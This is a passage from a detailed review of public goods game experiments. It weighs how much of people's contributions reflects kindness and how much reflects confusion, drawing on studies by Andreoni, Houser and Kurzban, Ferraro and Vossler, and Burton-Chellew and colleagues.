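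Burton-Chellew and West do not deny that players respond to each other. When participants in the 2013 experiment could see others' contributions but not their earnings, they showed some conditional cooperation. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015) reanalysed the same data and found that this conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were clearer. It concluded that social preferences, "if they exist", were more anti-social than pro-social. Burton-Chellew and West also accept that learning and social preferences may interact.

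Researchers also disagree about how many participants are confused. Burton-Chellew and West cite early studies that estimated around half, and later ones using the strategy method that estimated only 4 to 10 percent. The lower estimates probably miss anyone who misreads the payoffs but fills in an orderly table. Even on the higher estimate, confusion does not explain the behaviour of about half of the participants.

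## The case for a mixture and Andreoni's payment-by-rank experiment

If confusion explains why at most about half of the participants contribute, something else must explain the rest. Many economists conclude that kindness and confusion both play a part, perhaps even in the same person at different points in a session. On this view, the disagreement is about how much each explains.

Andreoni made the first systematic attempt to measure kindness and confusion separately. He kept the rules of the public goods game but paid some participants by rank, so that a kind person would have little reason to give. He attributed the giving that remained to confusion.

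### Three ways to run the same game

Andreoni recruited 120 students from intermediate economics classes, 40 at a time, and split each set of 40 at random between two rooms. Everyone played ten rounds of his standard game in randomly re-formed groups of five, and each player had 60 tokens. Each token a player kept earned that player one cent, and each token put in the pot earned every member of the group half a cent. Participants wrote their decisions on paper forms, and a computer printed an earnings report for each participant after every round.

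Each room played under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Report gives the participant's rank in the group | Payment for the round |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | No | Earnings from the game |
| RegRank | Yes | Earnings from the game |
| Rank | Yes | A fixed sum for each rank |

In the Rank condition, the person who earned the most in the game received 95 cents, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents in order of their earnings. Tied members split the payments for their ranks equally, so the group of five always received 4 dollars in total.

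Giving nothing is still the best choice in Rank. All five get the same amount from the pot, so whoever keeps the most tokens earns the most in the game and comes first. But the members can no longer gain by giving together:

| What the five members give | Payment in Regular and RegRank | Payment in Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 60 cents each | 80 cents each |
| One gives 60, four give 0 | Giver 30, others 90 | Giver 65, others 83.75 |
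| Three give 60, two give 0 | Givers 90, others 150 | Givers 72.7, others 91 |
| All five give 60 | 150 cents each | 80 cents each |

When three people give everything in the ordinary game, each earns 90 cents instead of 60, though the two free riders earn even more. Doing the same in Rank lowers each of the three contributors' earnings from 80 cents to less than 73.

The change also makes altruism much more expensive. In Regular, a lone giver loses 30 cents and the other four gain 120 cents in total, so an altruist will give if she values other people's money at more than a quarter of her own. In Rank, she loses 15 cents and the others gain 15 cents in total, so she would have to value their money more than her own. A person who simply enjoys giving could still give.

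Rank players are both told their rank and paid by it, so comparing Rank with Regular alone would not separate the two effects. A player told he came fourth may realize that giving loses money, or he may start to care about coming first. RegRank players are also told their rank but are paid in the ordinary way, so the difference between RegRank and Rank comes from the payment rule. Andreoni also kept the stakes similar. The gap between first and last place is 30 cents, the same amount a participant in the ordinary game loses by giving all 60 tokens, and the average payment of 80 cents matches what people earned in a trial run of RegRank.

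### Counting the people who gave

As Andreoni expected, people gave most in Regular and least in Rank. In round ten, 22 of the 40 participants in Regular gave something, compared with 14 of 40 in RegRank and 3 of 40 in Rank. He counted the 3 as confused. RegRank had 11 more contributors than Rank, although both conditions provided the same information, and he counted those 11 as kind. Regular, where people did not learn their rank, had 8 more contributors than RegRank. Learning their rank could have cleared up people's confusion or discouraged their kindness, so he did not classify those 8 as either.

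These are differences between separate sets of people, and nobody can point to the 11 kind individuals. The method relies on random assignment to make the three sets alike. The next table applies it to other rounds, with the lower three rows as shares of the people who contributed in Regular:

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average of all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders in Regular | 20% | 25% | 45% | 27.75% |
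| Free riders in RegRank | 10% | 35% | 65% | 43.25% |
| Free riders in Rank | 35% | 80% | 92.5% | 74.5% |
| Kindness (Rank free riders minus RegRank free riders) | 31% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Confusion (Rank contributors) | 81% | 27% | 14% | 33% |
| Undetermined (RegRank free riders minus Regular free riders) | −13% | 13% | 36% | 23% |

Kindness would account for an average of 43 percent of contributors if all the undetermined contributors were confused, and 67 percent if they were all kind. Andreoni summarises this range as about half kindness and half confusion.

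The figure in round 1 is negative because 36 people gave something in RegRank and only 32 did in Regular, which makes kindness and confusion add up to 112 percent. Nobody had yet received a report on their rank, so the extra four contributors may well be due to chance. The 81 percent for confusion is therefore a rough figure.

The evidence that confusion fell is much stronger. In the Rank condition, the number of contributors dropped from 26 in the first round to 8 in the fifth and 3 in the tenth. The share of contributors attributed to kindness grew over the first five rounds, and Andreoni suspects that frustrated kindness caused much of the later decline in giving. *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Ferraro and Vossler, 2010) reports instead that confusion did not fade with repetition.

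### Counting the tokens

These shares treat a person who gives 1 token the same as a person who gives 60. Tokens give a different picture:

| | Regular | RegRank | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, as a share of the endowment | 44.07% | 22.79% | 12.55% |
| Participants who gave something | 72.25% | 56.75% | 25.5% |
| Average gift among those who gave | 37 tokens | 24 tokens | 30 tokens |

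People gave 12.55 percent of their tokens in Rank, about 28 percent of what they gave in Regular, and Andreoni attributes this part to confusion. They gave 10.24 percentage points more in RegRank than in Rank, and he attributes this difference, about 23 percent of giving in Regular, to kindness. The remaining 48 percent could be due to either or both, so kindness could account for anything from 23 to 72 percent of the tokens given in Regular.

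The two methods differ because learning one's rank reduced the size of gifts more than the number of givers. Many people in RegRank kept giving but gave less. They still count as contributors, so counting people leaves only a quarter of the giving undetermined, while counting tokens leaves about half. An even split between kindness and confusion is still near the middle of the wider range, but it requires dividing the undetermined tokens about equally, and nothing in the experiment supports that.

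Later accounts have blurred the difference between Andreoni's result, which is a share of people, and estimates of the share of tokens contributed out of confusion. In *Can public goods experiments inform policy?*, Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler (2005) count his result among the four out of five studies that traced about half of all contributions to confusion. Another of the four is *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, in which Houser and Kurzban used computer co-players and attributed 54 percent of the tokens contributed to confusion. The agreement between their estimate and Andreoni's is therefore weaker than it looks.

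Andreoni's own lecture slides add to the muddle. They attribute about 20 percent of all the money given to confusion, but that figure matches the row of his 1995 table that measures kindness. (The row averages the ten rounds equally and arrives at 21 percent, slightly below the 23 percent for all tokens together.)

The problem is worst late in the game, when Andreoni thinks kindness was fading. Houser and Kurzban calculate that in rounds six to ten, 38 percent of the contributors and more than half of the contributions are undetermined.

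### Whether the giving in Rank measures confusion

Andreoni gives several reasons why Rank might overstate confusion. The payment rule complicates the instructions, so it may confuse people who would have understood the ordinary game. Ties can also reduce the loss from a mistake. If the other four members give nothing, a participant who gives all 60 tokens loses 30 cents in Regular but only 15 in Rank, and so has less reason to notice the mistake in Rank.

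Some giving in Rank may also be deliberate. One participant gave nothing for the first half of the experiment and then switched to giving all his tokens, to "give others a chance". He understood the game and was being kind, but his giving counts as confusion under the method. He was one of only three contributors in Rank in round ten, and his 60 tokens made up almost half of the roughly 130 they gave. Counting him as kind instead lowers confusion's share of contributors in that round from 14 to 9 percent.

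The design can also understate confusion. Subjects who mistakenly compare everyone giving with nobody giving would think that contributing is profitable in RegRank, where the payoffs are 150 cents and 60 cents, but not in Rank, where both are 80 cents. If they therefore give in RegRank but not in Rank, Andreoni's subtraction counts them as kind. The share due to kindness could then be lower than the 43 percent he presents as a minimum.

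Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) make this objection more generally in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, arguing that paying by rank changes the structure of the game, so mistakes in Rank may not measure mistakes in the standard version. Houser and Kurzban also note that Andreoni has to assume similar confusion in all his conditions. They emphasise how his design exaggerates confusion, but the faulty comparison between conditions could matter more, because it would affect many people in the same way.

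It is also unclear how learning their rank affected people. Andreoni wrote the instructions to avoid any suggestion of a tournament, but a person who learns every round that he came fourth may stop giving because he dislikes losing. In that case, much of the undetermined giving came from kindness that rivalry suppressed. However, *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that contributions fell faster when people received information about payoffs, and attributes this to learning, which would mean that more of the undetermined giving came from confusion.

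### The questionnaire after the game

Andreoni also checked for confusion after the last round by describing two situations like those in the experiment and asking every participant which choice would earn the most. Two people in each condition, or 6 of 120 in total, failed to answer correctly.

In the Regular condition, both of them had contributed in round ten. The other 20 contributors in that round could identify the choice that earned the most, yet they had just given money away. This is the experiment's best evidence that late contributors knew what they were doing, and it does not depend on a comparison between conditions.

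It is less informative about the early rounds, when most of the confusion occurred. A direct question can also prompt people to work out something they had not considered during play. Andreoni acknowledges that this may have happened to one of the Rank contributors who answered correctly.

The participants were also economics students, who may find such questions easier than most people do. In his slides, Andreoni describes an experiment by Marwell and Ames in which high-school students showed no significant free riding, while first-year economics graduate students free rode much more. The proportions he found among his own students may not hold for other groups.

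### Twenty people in a room

Andreoni told participants in the instructions that random regrouping left only a very small chance of being grouped with anyone more than once. But each room held 20 people, and each participant had four group members in each of ten rounds. That makes 40 pairings spread over 19 other people, so the average pair met about twice.

Participants were anonymous, so they still had little chance to build a reputation, but they met repeatedly, so one person's behaviour could affect many others. In *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed another of Andreoni's experiments from 1995, which also re-formed the groups at random. They found that contributions in one round depended strongly on what happened in earlier rounds, and concluded that regrouping does not make the rounds independent.

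Andreoni's results are less certain than his statistical tests suggest, because the tests treat the 40 people in each condition as separate observations even though they played in just two rooms. A few unusually generous or selfish players could have shifted the giving of a whole room. The gap between Regular and Rank is probably too large to have arisen this way, but the smaller differences that separate kindness from undetermined giving could more easily have done so.

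### Models in which kindness and error work together

Other economists have estimated the mixture with statistical models. Anderson and colleagues assume that people make errors, but make costly ones less often. For a person who cares only about money, the probability of contributing *x* tokens is proportional to

exp(−(1 − *m*) × *x* / *s*)

where *s* measures how prone the person is to error. The cost of giving a token is 1 − *m*, so larger contributions become less likely. When *s* is close to zero, the person almost always gives nothing. When *s* is very large, every amount is about equally likely and the average contribution approaches half the endowment.

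Random errors of this kind cannot raise the expected contribution above half of the endowment. Andreoni's participants in the Regular condition gave 56, 60 and 55 percent in the first three rounds. Random error alone is therefore a poor explanation of those rounds, and either kindness or a misreading that many people shared must also have raised contributions. In the Rank condition, the first-round average was 33 percent, which random error alone could produce.

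The model also suggests that contributions may not divide neatly into a share due to kindness and a share due to confusion. Suppose that *s* is 10 cents in Andreoni's game. A selfish player would give about 17 tokens on average, all of them by mistake. If she instead valued other people's money at a tenth of her own, she would still give nothing without errors, because a tenth is below the quarter needed to make giving worthwhile. But her concern for others would lower the net cost of giving a token from 0.5 cents to 0.3, so she would make larger mistakes and give about 21 tokens. The additional tokens require both her kindness and her errors, so assigning them to either one would be arbitrary.

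Anderson and colleagues fitted the model to earlier experiments by Isaac, Walker and others. They found significant amounts of both error and altruism, but no sign of warm glow.

Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, separated kindness from confusion in a different way. They gave 48 economics students in Barcelona a new value for their tokens each round, between 1 and 20 points per token kept. A token given was worth either 6 or 10 points to each of the four group members. When it was worth 10, a selfish person who made no mistakes would give tokens with a private value below 10 and keep those worth more. Someone who consistently gave tokens worth up to 14 would be giving up as much as 4 points per token to help the others, while someone who gave tokens worth 18 but sometimes kept tokens worth 5 would be making errors.

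The point at which people switch from giving to keeping measures their kindness, and their inconsistency around that point measures error. Palfrey and Prisbrey concluded that random variation and a few altruists accounted for the excess giving. Groups were fixed in half of the sessions and randomly reshuffled in the other half. This made little difference, except that reshuffling slightly increased random variation, which supports Andreoni's view that reputation explains little of the giving.

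Their method can still misclassify confusion as kindness. A participant who consistently overestimates his own return from the pot will switch at too high a value, as an altruist does. The method measures mistakes as error only if they vary from one decision to the next.

Researchers who agree that contributions reflect both kindness and confusion still disagree about the kind of kindness. In *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) reported a second experiment with changing token values. They found a warm-glow effect that was small on average and varied between people, but no altruism. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) varied the giver's own return separately from the return to the others and, according to Cotten and colleagues, found significant altruism and error but no warm glow.

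## Contributions to computer co-players and what they show

Andreoni removed the reason to be kind by changing how he paid participants, but the new payment rule may also have affected their mistakes. Other economists kept the payment rule and replaced the other group members with computer programs. They told participants that the programs' contributions were already fixed, and counted whatever participants still gave as confusion. Giving to a program benefits no other participant and can't lead the program to give more later, so this control removes both kindness and the wish to encourage others to give.

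### Giving to people and giving to programs

Houser and Kurzban made this comparison with undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Twenty played ten rounds in five fixed groups of four, with 50 tokens each per round and an *m* of 0.5. Another 32 each played with three programs, which together gave three quarters of what the average human group had given in the same round. In round one, for example, the human groups averaged 124 of their 200 tokens, so the programs gave 93 of 150. Each participant saw the programs' total before deciding and was reminded that her choice would not affect it. In round one, she would earn 96.5 cents by giving nothing and 71.5 cents by giving everything.

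| | Round 1 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given in groups of people | 62% | 51% | 52.8% |
| Given in groups with programs | 46% | 14% | 28.6% |
| Difference | 16 points | 37 points | 24.2 points |
| Confusion as a share of giving | 74% | 27% | 54% |

Houser and Kurzban attribute the contributions in the second row to confusion and the difference between the rows to social motives. Because contributions fell faster with programs than with people, they also conclude that reduced confusion can explain the whole decline in the human groups.

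The same subtraction implies that social giving more than doubled, from 16 to 37 percent of the endowment, while the groups' total giving was falling. That is odd, because Andreoni's idea of frustrated kindness implies that social giving should fall. The wish to encourage others doesn't explain the increase either, since it should have disappeared by the last round.

The human groups may have been unusual. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that their participants cooperated more than is normal. The 20 people were also in only five groups, whose members could see and respond to each other's total giving, so one or two generous groups could have kept the average up. The 32 people who played with programs came from three later sessions, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with people or programs. This last problem is probably minor, because an earlier version was run alongside the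 human groups, using programs that gave the same amount every round, and it produced very similar results.

### Whether confusion is equal in both conditions

The subtraction works only if people are as confused when playing with programs as with other people. Houser and Kurzban assume this but point out why it may be false. A player who already knows what the programs will give has only her own choice to think about, and may see more easily that each token costs her half a cent. If so, confusion would be lower with programs, and the subtraction would count some of the confusion in the human groups as kindness.

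This could produce the strange growth in social giving. If social motives had added a steady 16 points in every round, confusion in the human groups would have fallen from 46 to 35 percent of the endowment, instead of from 46 to 14, and every contribution in the table would be the same. The data therefore fit either growing kindness or slower learning among people who played with people. Cotten and colleagues also object that participants learned the programs' contributions before choosing, whereas people in the human groups learned the others' contributions only after choosing.

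Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment on Houser and Kurzban's paper, add that confused players may imitate others, and may imitate people and programs differently. They instead ran a control much like the black box, in which 60 students at the University of Adelaide chose numbers for 20 rounds without knowing that they were in a public goods game. Average choices fell from 53.4 to 35.7 percent of the maximum, while contributions in the ordinary game fell from 57.7 to 16.6 percent.

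Subtracting these figures in the same way puts kindness at 4 points in the first round and minus 19 in the last. The last figure is negative because people who don't know the rules take longer to stop giving than people who have read them, not because the players came to dislike each other. The estimate of kindness is therefore too high if the control group is not confused enough and too low if it is too confused. Bayer and colleagues treat Houser and Kurzban's explanation of the entire decline as an upper limit and put the lower limit at 41 percent. In a revised version of their study, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), they conclude that confused players do not necessarily make cooperation look higher than it is.

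The subtraction also assumes that what people give out of kindness comes on top of what they give out of confusion. A participant who wrongly thinks that giving to the pot is profitable might give all 50 of her tokens when she plays with programs. If she gives the same 50 when she plays with people, her measured kindness is zero, even if she would have knowingly given up 20 tokens to help them.

### Sealed envelopes and twins

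*Detecting Other-Regarding Behavior with Virtual Players* (Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe, 2000) independently developed a similar control and used it in a single round, which avoids the question of how fast people learn. According to Cotten and colleagues, the participants were 85 economics students at Cornell University who had all taken part in experiments before. Each had $12 and belonged to a group of 21. Each dollar contributed returned 7 cents to every member, up to a limit of $7 each, so the giver lost 93 cents and the other 20 members gained $1.40 in total.

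The students gave $2.14 on average when they played with people and $1.16 with programs. Confusion again accounts for 54 percent of giving, but the match with Houser and Kurzban is partly luck, since giving to programs was about 10 percent of the endowment at Cornell and almost 29 percent in Arizona. The Cornell result is still surprising because these students had some training in economics and got so little back from the pot.

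Women gave more than men both to people (2.69 dollars against 1.77) and to programs (2.08 dollars against 0.84). Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves 61 cents for women and 93 cents for men as the part attributed to concern for others. With 85 students divided into four sets, these figures are too uncertain to show that men were kinder. But without the programs, an experimenter could have mistaken women's larger contributions to people for greater kindness, when the difference may have come from confusion.

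Ferraro and Vossler extended the method to repeated play. In the version of their study that Cotten and colleagues describe, 160 students at Georgia State University played 25 rounds in groups of four with an *m* of 0.5. Half played with people. Each of the other 80 had a "twin" in a human group and played with three programs that repeated, round by round, the choices of the other three people in the twin's group. The twins therefore saw the same contributions at the same point in each round, and differed only in whether they were playing with people.

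Participants who played with programs also had a sealed envelope on their desks containing the programs' choices for every round. They could open it at the end to check that the experimenters had not changed those choices in response to what the participants did.

Participants contributed an average of 32.5 percent of their endowment when playing with people and 16.8 percent when playing with computer programs, so confusion accounts for 52 percent of the contributions made with people. This is stronger evidence than Houser and Kurzban's, because the sample was three times as large and the two conditions were more alike. In round 25, participants playing with programs were still contributing about 10 percent of their tokens.

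Ferraro and Vossler found that giving to programs fell over the 25 rounds largely because the programs' own contributions were falling. Someone who understood the payoffs and cared only about money would have ignored what the programs gave. These participants seem to have treated it as a hint about the best choice, and Cotten and colleagues call them "herders". This result counts against Houser and Kurzban's assumption that mistakes do not depend on what the rest of the group gives. Ferraro and Vossler also deny that confusion fades with repetition, because a player who copies falling contributions will give less without having learned anything about the payoffs.

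Some participants may follow the programs' contributions without drawing any conclusion from them. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* lists both confusion and anchoring as possible sources of conditional cooperation. Anchoring means letting a number influence a choice although it has no bearing on the payoffs. In either case, a person's contributions can rise and fall with the group's even when there is nobody to cooperate with. The contribution tables that people fill in for computer co-players also suggest this.

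### Gifts that grow with a program's earnings

Cotten and colleagues used the method to check the experiment in which Goeree, Holt and Laury had found altruism. Students at the University of Tennessee made ten separate decisions, each with 25 tokens, and learned the results only at the end. Keeping a token always earned 5 cents. Giving it earned the giver 2 or 4 cents and each other group member between 2 and 12 cents, depending on the decision. Twenty-three students played with people and 30 with programs.

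Four of the ten decisions test directly whether gifts grow with the good they do, as an altruist's should. In each, the group had two members and a token given cost the giver exactly 1 cent. Only the other player's gain varied:

| The other player's gain per token | Tokens given to a person | Tokens given to a program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 cents | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| 6 cents | 9.7 | 7.7 |
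| 12 cents | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Gifts to programs more than doubled as the program's supposed gain increased, although no other participant received anything. When Cotten and colleagues fitted a statistical model of altruism to the data, people appeared willing to give up 5 to 15 cents to raise another person's earnings by a dollar, depending on the version of the model. For a program, the figures were 4 to 16 cents. An experimenter with only the data on human co-players would have reported altruism, with no way to discover that people treated programs much the same.

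Both kindness and confusion could explain the finding that contributions rise with *m*. In two of the decisions for groups of four, the change in payoffs amounted to raising *m* from 0.4 to 0.8. Average contributions rose by 4.7 tokens when the co-players were people and by 5.0 when they were programs, so an increase of this size does not require concern for others.

Over ten decisions, participants gave 8.8 tokens to people and 6.7 to programs, so Cotten and colleagues attribute about 75 percent of the giving to confusion. They think participants misunderstood how the other player's return affected their own earnings. The instructions gave the combined return on a token as well as the separate returns, and a participant who mistakenly used the combined figure would have thought that tokens worth more to the other player were worth more to him.

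### Other reasons for giving to a program

Giving to programs counts as confusion only if people had no other reason for it. Houser and Kurzban note that money a participant fails to earn stays in the research budget, so people may give to the pot to benefit the experimenter. Andreoni's Rank condition excludes this motive because its total payout was fixed. The motive also fits the Tennessee results badly. In the four decisions in the table, each token given to a program saved the experimenters 1 cent, so someone who wanted to save them money had no reason to give more when the program's supposed gain was higher.

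Participants may also have wanted to avoid looking greedy, since Houser and Kurzban knew who was playing with computer programs. This explanation is harder to rule out, because keeping everything might feel greedier when a contributed token appears to do more good.

Others may not have believed what they read. Houser and Kurzban announced at the start that some people in the room would play with each other and some with computers, and a suspicious participant might have wondered which group he was in. The sealed envelopes address only part of this doubt, because they let participants confirm that the choices were fixed in advance but not that nobody collects a program's earnings.

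The instructions did little to settle that point. Houser and Kurzban told both sets of participants that each token in the pot earned half a cent for "EVERY member of the group", and they had just described the robots as players in that group. They did not explain what would happen to the robots' half-cents. Cotten and colleagues wrote that the programs would "earn" money, with the quotation marks in the original, and that the programs behaved "as if they were real students". A participant could reasonably have imagined that a person would receive the programs' earnings. To measure how much this matters, an experimenter could tell some participants that nobody receives a program's earnings and others that a particular person does, and compare what they give.

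Habit may be the most important of these alternatives. People who bring a habit of generosity into the laboratory may give without asking who benefits. The Tennessee experiment shows some sign of this. In nine of the ten decisions, at least half of the participants who played with programs gave something. Yet only 13 of all 53 participants answered wrongly when Cotten and colleagues later offered them $1.50 to identify the contribution that would have earned them the most. Unless nearly all of those 13 had played with programs, some participants who gave to programs could later identify the most profitable choice.

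Cotten and colleagues think that some of them worked out the answer only when asked, and suspect that some who answered "zero" still misunderstood the game. A group discussion after Ferraro and Vossler's experiment showed that many participants had mistaken the game for an assurance game, in which giving everything is risky but pays off if everyone else does the same. Comments that Houser and Kurzban collected also point to plain misunderstanding. One participant wrote, "I received a larger payoff by investing in the group exchange".

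Habit helps the kindness side less than it may seem to. If a participant gives to programs because she is used to giving in groups, then "confusion" is the wrong name for it, and the 54 percent is too high. But the same habit would make her give among anonymous strangers who will never know who she is, so the experimenter could learn little from those gifts about how much she values the strangers' earnings. A defender of kindness can answer that giving to strangers does help someone, and that a habit of helping people is a large part of what we mean by kindness. This is a fair point about the word, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that the size of a gift shows how the giver weighs other people's money against her own.

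Computer co-players are better suited to measuring how much more people give when somebody can benefit. The difference was about 24 percent of the endowment in Houser and Kurzban's experiment and 16 percent in Ferraro and Vossler's. It was about 8 percent in both the Cornell and Tennessee experiments, where no one could hope to influence later choices. These two figures are the better guide to kindness alone because slower learning cannot have raised them, though a stronger habit of giving when playing with people still might have. Eight percent is not negligible, but it is much less than the half of the endowment that people typically give in a first round.

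### Investments and good causes

Ferraro and Vossler blame much of the confusion on the way experimenters describe the game. Houser and Kurzban's participants read that they were in a study of "investment behavior" and could earn a considerable amount if they made "good investment decisions". People usually invest to make a profit, so the word may suggest that contributing to the pot is profitable. Ferraro and Vossler report that changing the instructions can substantially reduce confusion and alters how much people give.

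A member of Cotten's team tried different wording with 25 students in two sections of an environmental economics course. The instructions compared the decision to being asked for money for a cause and added that it was fine to contribute nothing. Before the first round, all but three students named zero as the choice that would earn them the most. Contributions started at about 50 percent and were still about 40 percent in round ten.

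These students evidently knew that giving cost them money and gave anyway, which supports the kindness explanation better than most of the results with programs do. But the stakes were low, since only four randomly chosen people would be paid, at 4 cents a token, and nobody played with programs for comparison. The talk of a cause may also have made the students more generous, as Cotten and colleagues acknowledge. Wording that clarifies the payoffs can also imply that people ought to give.

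## Whether conditional cooperation is a preference or a mistake

The kindness side relies heavily on the strategy method, in which people fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each amount that others might give. Many enter larger contributions when others give more, and neither guesses about other players nor hopes of influencing them can explain this pattern. But the tables are poor evidence of kindness if people fill them in the same way when nobody can benefit. Ferraro and Vossler found this with 40 participants who played with computer programs, and Burton-Chellew and his colleagues have since tested it twice with more people.

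### The same types with computer co-players

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had 72 people in Oxford fill in the contribution table for a game with computer co-players. About half were conditional cooperators, and the participants divided into much the same types as people who play with other humans. They also played an ordinary game with human co-players, and their behaviour in the two settings was correlated.

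The researchers asked participants how to earn the most money. Conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand this, and most of them answered wrongly, although everyone had gone through the standard control questions. People who misunderstood also gave more. (What a wrong answer to such a question proves is still in dispute, as Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) show in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*.)

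The link between misunderstanding the payoffs and conditional cooperation could run in either direction. Misunderstanding may lead people to match others' contributions, but people who have already decided to match also have little reason to work out which contribution would earn them the most. The second explanation doesn't easily explain why people also match computers, since a wish to be fair to other people gives them no reason to do so.

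### How matching can look profitable

Many participants seem to mistake the game for an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which giving pays only if the others give too. Suppose a participant thinks the pot works like this, so that it pays each player 1.6 tokens for every token given by the least generous member. If the other three give 10 each, she would expect the earnings in the right-hand column:

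| Own contribution | Earnings in the real game | Earnings in the game she imagines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 20 |
| 5 | 29 | 23 |
| 10 | 26 | 26 |
| 15 | 23 | 21 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 |

In the imagined game, each token she contributes costs her 1 and returns 1.6 until she matches the others' contribution, and any token beyond that returns nothing. She therefore earns the most by matching the others, however much they give. If she cares only about money, she will write 0 in the first row, 1 in the second and so on up to 20, just as a perfectly fair-minded person would. She will write the same numbers when the other players are computers, because in her version of the game it makes no difference who they are.

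The two games also pay the same whenever everyone gives the same amount: each player gets 20 tokens if all give nothing, 26 if all give 10 and 32 if all give 20. She can therefore work through any number of such examples without discovering her mistake. If she realises that an average of 10 may include someone who gave only 6, she may write a little less than 10 to be safe, which would look like the "self-serving bias" that Fischbacher and colleagues saw in most of their conditional cooperators.

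Real participants probably have vaguer ideas than this. But they only need to believe that the best contribution depends on what others give, and the layout of the task encourages that belief. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West suggest that when an experimenter asks for 21 separate answers, people may assume the answers should differ, even if they can't see why.

### Two tables from each person

The 2016 study compared its participants with people in other researchers' experiments, so it could not show how one person's table changes when the co-players change. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had 845 people at the University of Lausanne fill in two tables, one for human co-players and one for computers. The game was the usual one, with four players, 20 tokens each and an *m* of 0.4. Participants read that each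 computer would contribute a random amount and that only their own earnings were at stake. They had to click a button marked "I understand that I am in a group with the computer only" before continuing.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Exact matchers (among the conditional cooperators) | 10% | 8% |
| Average entry in the table | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

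Contributions to computers were 89 percent as large as contributions to people. Of the 761 participants who gave people anything, 24 percent filled in the same 21 numbers for computers as for people.

Some participants filled in the two tables one after the other, and others saw them side by side. In every version, between 62 and 73 percent cooperated conditionally with the computers. The difference between the co-players is very easy to notice when the tables are side by side, so inattention does not explain the similarity well.

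The researchers also varied the starting values in the boxes. Most participants started with empty boxes, but 64 started with a 0 in every box and another 64 with a 20. Anyone who understood the game and wanted money could leave the zeros unchanged in the table for playing with computers, but only 19 of the first 64 did so, and 37 replaced them with a conditional pattern. Among those who started with 20s, one person entered all zeros for the computers, and 81 percent cooperated with them conditionally.

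The conditional cooperators typed new numbers and still chose ones that lost them money. Laziness could explain why someone leaves a 20 in place, especially since giving all 20 tokens cost only about half a Swiss franc, but a table full of 20s does not count as conditional cooperation. The defaults evidently influenced people, since far fewer free rode when the boxes started at 20. A default of 20 doesn't change the payoffs, so its influence suggests that many participants had no firm idea of what they wanted to give.

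### What the 7 percent counts

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin combined the two tables to sort people into overall types. They counted someone as a free rider only if every entry was zero. A conditional cooperator's entries had to correlate above 0.5 with the others' average contribution, and the entry for full contributions by the others had to exceed the person's mean entry.

By these rules, 550 people (65 percent), whom the researchers labelled *Homo irrationalis*, cooperated conditionally with both people and computers. Another 73 (9 percent) gave nothing to either. Only 61 (7 percent) were "true" conditional cooperators, who cooperated conditionally with people but gave nothing to computers.

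The 7 percent does not estimate how many people care about others, because the rules classify participants by the shape of their contribution tables, regardless of how much they give. Imagine a participant who matches people exactly, from 0 up to 20 tokens, but gives computers nothing when they average less than 10 tokens and one token when they average 10 or more. Over the whole table, she gives people 210 tokens and computers 11. Her contributions rise in both cases, so she is classified as *Homo irrationalis*, along with participants who treated people and computers identically.

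Few participants can be like her, however, because the average entry was only 0.8 tokens higher with people than with computers. If the 61 true conditional cooperators gave people 8 tokens on average, they would account for almost 0.6 of that difference. The remaining 784 participants would then have given people an average of just 0.2 tokens more than they gave computers, although large differences in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

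The same results look better for the kindness side if one starts with the people who clearly knew how to earn the most. When playing with computers, 140 participants entered zero for every case. With people, 73 of them again gave nothing, but 61, or 44 percent, cooperated conditionally. So among those who showed that they understood the payoffs, conditional cooperation was nearly as common as free riding. These 140 are only a sixth of the sample and may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, nobody knows what the confused majority would do if they understood the game, because the choices of a person who thinks she earns more by matching others' contributions don't reveal whether she would still match them if she knew it lost her money.

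Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin do not rule out social preferences or claim that confusion explains all behaviour in public goods games. They accept that an ingrained habit of cooperating could explain why people give to computers, but they object to treating giving as a misfiring habit when the co-players are computers and as a reasoned choice when they are human.

### Matching only when it helps

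If conditional cooperators copy others without understanding the payoffs, they should keep copying even when it hurts them and everyone else. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, built games in which copying can do this. Their 148 participants at the University of East Anglia filled in contribution tables for four games, in groups of four with 20 tokens each. They received no feedback between games and were paid for one game, drawn at random at the end.

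The first was the ordinary linear game, in which a token was worth £1 to the person who kept it, or 40p to every member if contributed. In the other three, a contributed token still paid 40p to each member, but each additional token a person kept was worth less than the one before. In the simplest of these, the first token kept was worth £1.15, the thirteenth 43p and the fourteenth 37p. A person who wants only money should therefore keep 13 tokens and contribute 7, whatever the others do.

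Anyone who gives less than 7 tokens in that game makes the whole group poorer. If the others give 3 each, a participant who matches them keeps four extra tokens worth £1.12 in total, but giving those tokens would have returned £1.60 to her and £1.60 to each of the others. If the others give 15 each, matching them costs her £1.92 compared with giving 7, but the other three gain £9.60 between them. Someone who copies others blindly will match in both cases, while someone who understands the game and wants to cooperate will match only in the second.

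In the remaining two games, the contribution that earned the most depended on what the others gave:

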